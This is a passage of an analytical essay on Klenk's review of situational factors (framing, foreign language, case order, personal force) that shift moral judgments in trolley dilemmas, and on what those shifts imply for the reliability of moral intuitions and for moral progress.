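This effect comes more from information than from phrasing. The same is true of a factor Klenk calls accessibility, which raised utilitarian judgments by .20 in one study of 299 people. Petko Kusev's team rewrote the classic dilemmas to spell out all the consequences of every possible action, according to the Psychonomic Society's *when more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice*. Readers who change their answer after learning more about the consequences are responding to something that clearly matters.

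Valence framing describes the same facts as either lives saved or lives lost. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem, an outbreak is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone. The certain option was preferred by 72% of participants when it was described as saving 200 people, but by only 22% when it was described as 400 people dying. That difference is equivalent to an effect size (d) of about 1.2.

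The average effect is much smaller. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 109 articles with 49,564 participants and found *d* = 0.50 in experiments where each person saw one version. Published results clustered suspiciously close to the threshold for significance. After trim-and-fill added 93 apparently missing results, the estimate fell to 0.22, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.28. An effect of that size would move approval from 50% to about 60%.

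Even the corrected figure is weak evidence about trolley cases, because 207 of the 243 effect sizes came from the disease problem or close variants of it. In that problem, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, and nobody has to be harmed to save anyone else. To include trolley cases, McDonald and colleagues had to treat the utilitarian option as the counterpart of the certain one. They followed Petrinovich and O'Neill, whose participants were more likely to agree to act when the wording was about saving people rather than killing them. Valence framing therefore seems to affect responses to sacrificial dilemmas, but the meta-analysis doesn't estimate the size of that effect separately.

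### Foreign language

Costa and colleagues (2014) found that people gave more utilitarian answers when they read dilemmas in a foreign language than in their native one. Language became the most studied factor in Klenk's table, with an effect of .39 from nine studies and 2,033 participants. Other researchers now take precautions against this effect; Bago and colleagues, for example, analysed only people who had answered in a native language.

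The main counterevidence in his review comes from Chan and colleagues, who only partly replicated the effect in Chinese-English bilinguals. The effect appeared in some cases and not in others, and whether a dilemma was personal or impersonal did not explain the difference. Klenk concludes that the effect could be an artefact of the dilemmas researchers happened to use.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the foreign-language effect. Using a foreign language might slow people down and make them think, or it might weaken the emotional force of the words. Klenk gives both explanations. In his introduction, he suggests that a foreign language probably stimulates cognitive control, but in a later table he lists it among the factors that inhibit System 1.

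Muda and colleagues found that using a foreign language weakens both aversion to harm and concern for the greater good. This counts against the explanation that people think harder in a foreign language, since Greene's theory predicts that harder thinking would strengthen the utilitarian inclination. Dulled emotion fits better, because a weaker aversion to harm would raise approval of the sacrifice, but it doesn't explain why concern for the greater good also weakens.

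Simple misunderstanding could produce both results. Suppose that native readers refuse the sacrifice in 80% of ordinary dilemmas and refuse harm in 95% of the dilemmas where it does not serve the greater good. In the notation used earlier, U is .15 and D is .94. Now suppose that a quarter of foreign-language readers misunderstand the dilemmas and answer at random. Approval in the ordinary dilemmas rises from 20% to 27.5%, while U falls to .11 and D to .82, even though nobody has reflected more or felt less. In Switch, where most people approve, random answers would lower approval instead. To rule out misunderstanding, experimenters would need to check comprehension and test cases that most people approve of.

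### How strong the evidence is

Personal force has the best support of the four. A large team repeated the original comparison in a preregistered study and found the effect in all three clusters, but at well under half the size Klenk reported. Order comes next, since several groups have found the effect and Klenk reports no failed replications. The foreign-language effect rests on more studies than the order effect, but Chan and colleagues' result and the comprehension problem make it less secure.

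Wording comes last as a factor in sacrificial dilemmas. There is extensive evidence on valence framing, but most of it concerns a different problem. The evidence on action framing and action choice comes from five studies in total, and the direction of the action choice effect is uncertain.

The evidence for all four factors is stronger than the evidence for the largest effects in the table. The effect of 2.12 for intuitiveness comes from one study of 16 people, and the effect of 1.79 for serotonin, toward fewer utilitarian judgments, comes from one study of 24. If the 16 people formed two equal groups, only a difference of more than 1.07 standard deviations could have reached significance. For the 24, the threshold would be about .85. When journals favour significant results, studies this small can be published only if they find very large effects, whatever the true size. Klenk warns that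 results on factors tested in few experiments might come from differences in how the dilemmas were worded.

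## What shifting judgments show about moral intuitions and about dilemmas as evidence

If the order of two stories can change what people call wrong, their moral judgments may not deserve much trust. Klenk discusses this worry cautiously in one short subsection. He writes that the sheer number of situational factors "may deepen existing concerns" about the reliability of moral judgment, and that it challenges philosophers who think moral judgments mostly track moral truth. It could also be a problem for moral progress, if progress depends on judgments that situational factors do not affect. He does not claim to have shown that moral judgments are unreliable, or spell out an argument for that conclusion.

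Other philosophers have done so. A way of forming judgments is reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of correct ones, and the argument against moral judgments runs as follows:

1. People's judgments of a case vary with some factor.
2. The factor makes no difference to whether the act is right.
3. The variation is large.
4. So the way people form these judgments is unreliable.

Suppose someone approves of turning the trolley under one wording and condemns it under another. If the wording doesn't matter morally, one of the two judgments is wrong, and as McDonald and colleagues point out, we can know this without knowing which one. The argument therefore seems to require no view about the right answer to any dilemma. Several of Klenk's factors do shift people's judgments. The evidence is best for personal force, but whether force is morally irrelevant is disputed.

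### Which factors are morally irrelevant

Klenk says defenders of moral judgment have traditionally replied that some of these factors matter morally, and he cites the philosopher Frances Kamm as an example. On this view, a person who condemns Push because the agent uses a man's body as a means is responding to a reason. Klenk thinks this defence becomes harder to maintain as the list of factors grows, but whether it does depends on which factors researchers add.

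| Factor | Does it bear on whether the act is right? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the cases | No | Reading Push first changes nothing about the trolley in Switch |
| Foreign language | No | The act is the same in any language |
| Alcohol | No | The reader's drinking is not part of the case |
| Personal force | Disputed | Thomson thought that a shove infringes the victim's rights, but it may only trigger an emotional alarm |
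| Intention | Arguably yes | The doctrine of double effect treats aiming at a harm as worse than foreseeing it |
| Harm that would happen anyway | Arguably yes | If the man will die whatever the agent does, killing him costs him less |
| Relation to the victims | Arguably yes | Many people think we owe more to our own family than to strangers |

A utilitarian would also call force, intention and family ties irrelevant. An argument based on those factors therefore presupposes a moral theory, unlike one based on order, language or alcohol.

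Alcohol is morally irrelevant to the dilemmas, but its effect on judgments gives sceptics about moral intuitions little support. If drunk people judge differently from sober people, the natural conclusion is to distrust the drunk people's judgments. The same goes for stress, time pressure and distracting tasks, which make up a good part of Klenk's list. Order effects are more troubling because neither order of presenting the dilemmas impairs judgment, so there is no similar reason to distrust one set of answers over the other.

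Even the order of the cases may have some relevance to what a person should believe. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, list several competing explanations of order effects. People may carry the causal structure of one case over to the next, as Wiegmann and Waldmann proposed, or they may treat their verdict on the first case as evidence about the second. A reader who condemns Switch after thinking about Push might have learned something from Push. But learning can't explain everything, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order also influenced which general moral principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. All of them had read the same cases by that point, so they should have learned the same things.

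Klenk also offers a reading that weakens the sceptical worry. Bertram Gawronski and Jennifer Beer suggested that a response is utilitarian if it changes with the outcomes and deontological if it changes with the norms that apply. Klenk notes that most of the factors that lower utilitarian judgments seem to involve breaking a norm. If so, people may be responding to moral considerations, much as Kohlberg thought, and not only to irrelevant features of the situation.

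He overcounts the factors that support this reading. He lists 14 factors that lower utilitarian judgments and names five that involve no breach of a norm: serotonin, flowery language, stress, time delay and time pressure. But the remaining nine include cognitive load, such as memorising a string of digits, and reminders of one's own death, which don't involve a breach either. The reading works better for intention and personal force, which are also the kind of factor that Kamm's defence covers.

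### How much shifting is too much

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects to challenge moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. He argued that intuitions are unreliable when framing affects them, and that anyone who ought to know this needs independent confirmation before trusting them. He set no exact limit on acceptable error, but he said that a belief is unjustified if it is reasonable to put its chance of error as high as .45.

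Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepted his general standard but objected that he had never shown how large the chance of error was, since a real effect can be too small to matter. She proposed estimating that chance from the difference between two groups. In one experiment, a man lies about a defect in a car he is selling. When people read first about a stranger buying the car and last about a friend, 88% judged the lie to the friend to be worse. In the reverse order, 66% did. On her reading, there is a 22% chance that a person's answer depended on the order. She concluded from the studies she reviewed that about 80% of intuitions would stay the same.

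An order effect of the size Klenk estimates would move approval from 50% to 69%, so at least 19% of people would answer differently depending on the order. Each of them would be wrong in one of the two orders. If both orders are equally common, at least 9.5% of all answers would be wrong.

These are minimum figures, because some people may shift in the opposite direction. If 10% of people approve only in the first order, 29% must approve only in the second to produce the same difference, making 39% of people unstable. In principle the share could be as high as 81%. Order would then guarantee that 40.5% of answers are wrong, which is still just under .45.

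Disagreement is a bigger problem for reliability here than order effects. Averaged over the two orders, 59.5% of people approve. If the dilemma has one right answer for everybody, at least 40.5% of answers are wrong, even if nobody changes their mind. The order experiment adds evidence that some individuals are inconsistent by their own standards, and this is harder to dismiss as a difference in moral outlook than disagreement between people.

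McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, objected that Demaree-Cotton's estimate left out many published studies and that a difference between groups does not give the chance that a randomly chosen person's judgment depends on the frame. The second objection is right, because her method works only if nobody shifts against the general trend. The range from 19% to 81% illustrates the problem.

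They also concluded that intuitions are less reliable than she suggests, but their averages don't support this. By the conversion used earlier, their uncorrected estimate for valence framing amounts to a shift from 50% to 71%, close to her figure of about 20%. Correcting for publication bias reduces the shift to only about ten points.

To count the people who shift, researchers have to show the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing and concluded that their results strengthened the evidence against the reliability of moral judgments. A weakness of this design is that people who remember their first answer may repeat it to look consistent.

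Experiments can't determine how much unreliability is too much. McDonald and colleagues suggest that this depends on the stakes, so an error rate we could tolerate in a thought experiment might be unacceptable when a mistake could break up a family. That seems right, but it makes the conclusion much less general. It also leaves open which beliefs need checking. Hermann (2017) criticises Sinnott-Armstrong for inferring from a high error rate among moral beliefs in general that every one needs confirmation. Someone who wavers about Switch, for example, has little reason to doubt that torturing a child for fun is wrong.

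The sceptic also relies on the judgment that order and wording do not matter morally. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses an experiment in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a case are morally relevant. If that result holds up, the intuitions behind the second premise may be more stable than the verdicts they are used to criticise.

### From trolleys to moral judgment in general

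Klenk speaks of the reliability of moral judgment as a whole, but in his next subsection he says that results from sacrificial dilemmas do not carry over straightforwardly to moral judgment elsewhere. He even denies that these experiments are valid tests of moral judgment, though he accepts them as evidence about a subset of it. If he is right, his list can at most cast doubt on judgments about sacrificial dilemmas, and mainly about personal ones like Push.

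Experimenters also tend to choose cases that divide people, and answers shift most easily in those cases. An effect that raises approval from 50% to 69% in one case would raise it only from 98% to 99% in another. Most everyday moral judgments, such as that it is wrong to steal from a colleague, are probably closer to the second case.

Klenk cites a 2018 experiment by Dries Bostyn and two colleagues as evidence of the gap between the laboratory and real life. They told participants that five mice were about to receive an electric shock, which the participants could divert to a single mouse. The shock was fake, but the participants did not know that. People who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely to let the five mice be shocked as people who faced it. Participants' answers to standard dilemmas did not predict what they did with the mice.

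Klenk says that this study failed to produce the typical trolley effects. This is imprecise, because participants faced only one real choice, which resembled Switch, and none that resembled Push. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, a preprint, supports his point better because it found no such effect in real choices, but its participants' hypothetical answers did predict their behaviour. The two studies disagree on this point, so they cannot settle how far dilemma judgments predict behaviour.

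Whether a judgment is true is also a separate question from how people behave. Someone may correctly believe that diverting the shock is right and still be unable to press the button. Experiments with real consequences test whether dilemmas predict conduct, which need not interest a philosopher who uses dilemmas to ask what is right.

### Two uses of dilemmas

Philosophers such as Foot and Thomson use verdicts on dilemmas to test ethical theories. Unstable verdicts weaken the test, because a theory might pass or fail depending on which case the philosopher considered first.

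Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether philosophical training protects against order and framing effects. They found that neither effect appeared to be smaller, even among philosophers with a high level of expertise on the issues in question. This doesn't make every verdict useless as evidence, because philosophers can still look for verdicts that stay the same when the order and wording change, and give little weight to the rest.

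Moral judgments also depend on whether people judge cases one at a time or side by side. In *Moral preference reversals*, six studies with 719 participants compared sacrifices that differed in method and in the number of people saved. When people judged each act separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one to save a few. When they saw both acts together, the ranking reversed. Philosophers usually compare cases side by side, while many experimenters show each person only one. The two groups may therefore be collecting different data even when they use the same stories.

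Psychologists use dilemmas to find out how people judge, so for them a shift in answers is a finding. It becomes a problem when a factor varies without the experimenter's knowledge. Klenk often could not tell which dilemmas a study had used, or whether the researchers had changed the wording. He recommends that researchers share their materials and use a standard set of dilemmas under similar conditions, including room temperature. He admits that this could make it harder to generalise beyond that set, but as long as nothing better is available, he would rather improve the method than abandon it for more realistic scenarios.

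Sharing materials is a good idea, but Klenk's claim that results are almost certainly invalid without standardised or controlled materials is too strong. If researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same oddly worded dilemma, the wording cannot by itself produce a difference between the groups, though it can limit how far the result generalises. A small standard set would hide this problem. Chan and colleagues, for example, needed several dilemmas to see that the foreign-language effect depends on which one is used. A large, varied shared set would be better.

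Kahane raised a more basic objection in 2015, in *Sidetracked by Trolleys*. Utilitarianism requires people to care equally about everyone's welfare, which can mean giving away much of what they own, while approving of a sacrifice requires only accepting one harmful act to help a larger number of people. He and four colleagues found that people who approved of sacrifices tended to show more antisocial traits and no greater impartial concern for others. Psychologists who use these dilemmas to measure utilitarian thinking would therefore be measuring the wrong thing.

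Paul Conway, Greene and two others replied in 2018 with seven studies. They said they had always called a judgment utilitarian if it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives. They found that philosophers who identified as consequentialists were especially likely to approve of sacrifices. Using process dissociation, they also found that antisocial traits were associated with a weaker aversion to harm rather than a stronger utilitarian inclination, and that ordinary people's approval partly reflected a moral concern to minimise harm.

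This reply is a better defense of dilemmas than of conventional scoring, because Conway and colleagues reproduced many of Kahane's results when they scored responses conventionally. Most of the studies in Klenk's review also used conventional scoring.

### Moral progress and public opinion

Klenk and Sauer (2021), in *Moral Judgement and Moral Progress*, expand the review's brief remark about progress into a full argument. They say that leading theories of moral progress require people to judge without being influenced by morally irrelevant factors. They argue that such factors are pervasive and that people probably cannot correct for them, so full moral progress, meaning improvement in both belief and behaviour, is unlikely on those theories.

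Klenk and Sauer consider two kinds of theory about moral progress. End-point views measure progress by closeness to a goal, such as moral truth or Peter Singer's widening circle of concern. Functionalist views measure it by how well morality does its job, which for Philip Kitcher is to remedy failures of altruism. Klenk and Sauer argue that on either view somebody has to judge correctly what counts as an improvement. They think training people to resist bias won't solve the problem, because noticing a bias and correcting for it by the right amount takes the same kind of control.

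Their argument requires only some of the situational factors to be irrelevant, and they argue that many of the factors, such as stress and good moods, are ordinary parts of life. But they concede that nobody can yet tell how the findings carry over outside the laboratory. The fact that people are often stressed or in a good mood does not show that these states change their everyday moral judgments.

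Their first premise is also too strong. Progress requires judgments to improve, and they can improve while irrelevant factors continue to distort them. Suppose that 30% of a population would condemn slavery on reflection, and that irrelevant factors reverse one answer in ten at random. About 34% will then say they condemn it. If good arguments raise the underlying share to 90%, about 82% will say so, although people have gained no control over the irrelevant factors. A bias that always pushes in the same direction would be a greater obstacle, but the review does not show that situational factors work that way. Klenk and Sauer give the abolition of slavery as an example of progress, and the people who brought it about were presumably as susceptible to stress and framing as anyone else.

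Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell draw a hopeful conclusion from the same experiments. According to Rehren and Blunden, the two take order effects as a sign that people revise their moral views to make them consistent, which could drive progress. Rehren and Blunden reply that order effects have other explanations and that we can learn little about equality or inclusion from trolley cases. The second objection applies equally to Klenk and Sauer's pessimism.

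Liberti (2025), in *On the Relation between Epistemic Progress and Moral Progress*, accepts that people lack full control but denies that this rules out moral progress. People may already judge well enough in the abstract and mainly lack the motivation to act accordingly. Liberti is more interested in the philosopher Iris Murdoch's idea that moral improvement comes first and better understanding follows. In Murdoch's example, a mother thinks her daughter-in-law vulgar and juvenile. She suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, looks again, and comes to see the younger woman as refreshingly simple and youthful. The mother gives her daughter-in-law loving attention instead of trying to correct her own biases one by one, which Liberti calls "un-selfing".

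This plausibly explains how someone overcomes a grudge. It is less clear how it would help with the effects of order or wording, where the person has no selfish stake in the answer. Tiredness and distraction can also interfere with attention, so part of the problem of control may return.

Klenk ends with advice for policymakers. He imagines a referendum on limiting immigration and stipulates that both utilitarian and deontological considerations favour having no limit. Voters might still be swayed by whether the question is framed as setting up a limit or opposing one, or as saving people or stopping them from being killed. He therefore recommends presenting such choices with as little irrelevant variation as possible. A government could use these effects to win support, but Klenk warns that this would come close to manipulation.
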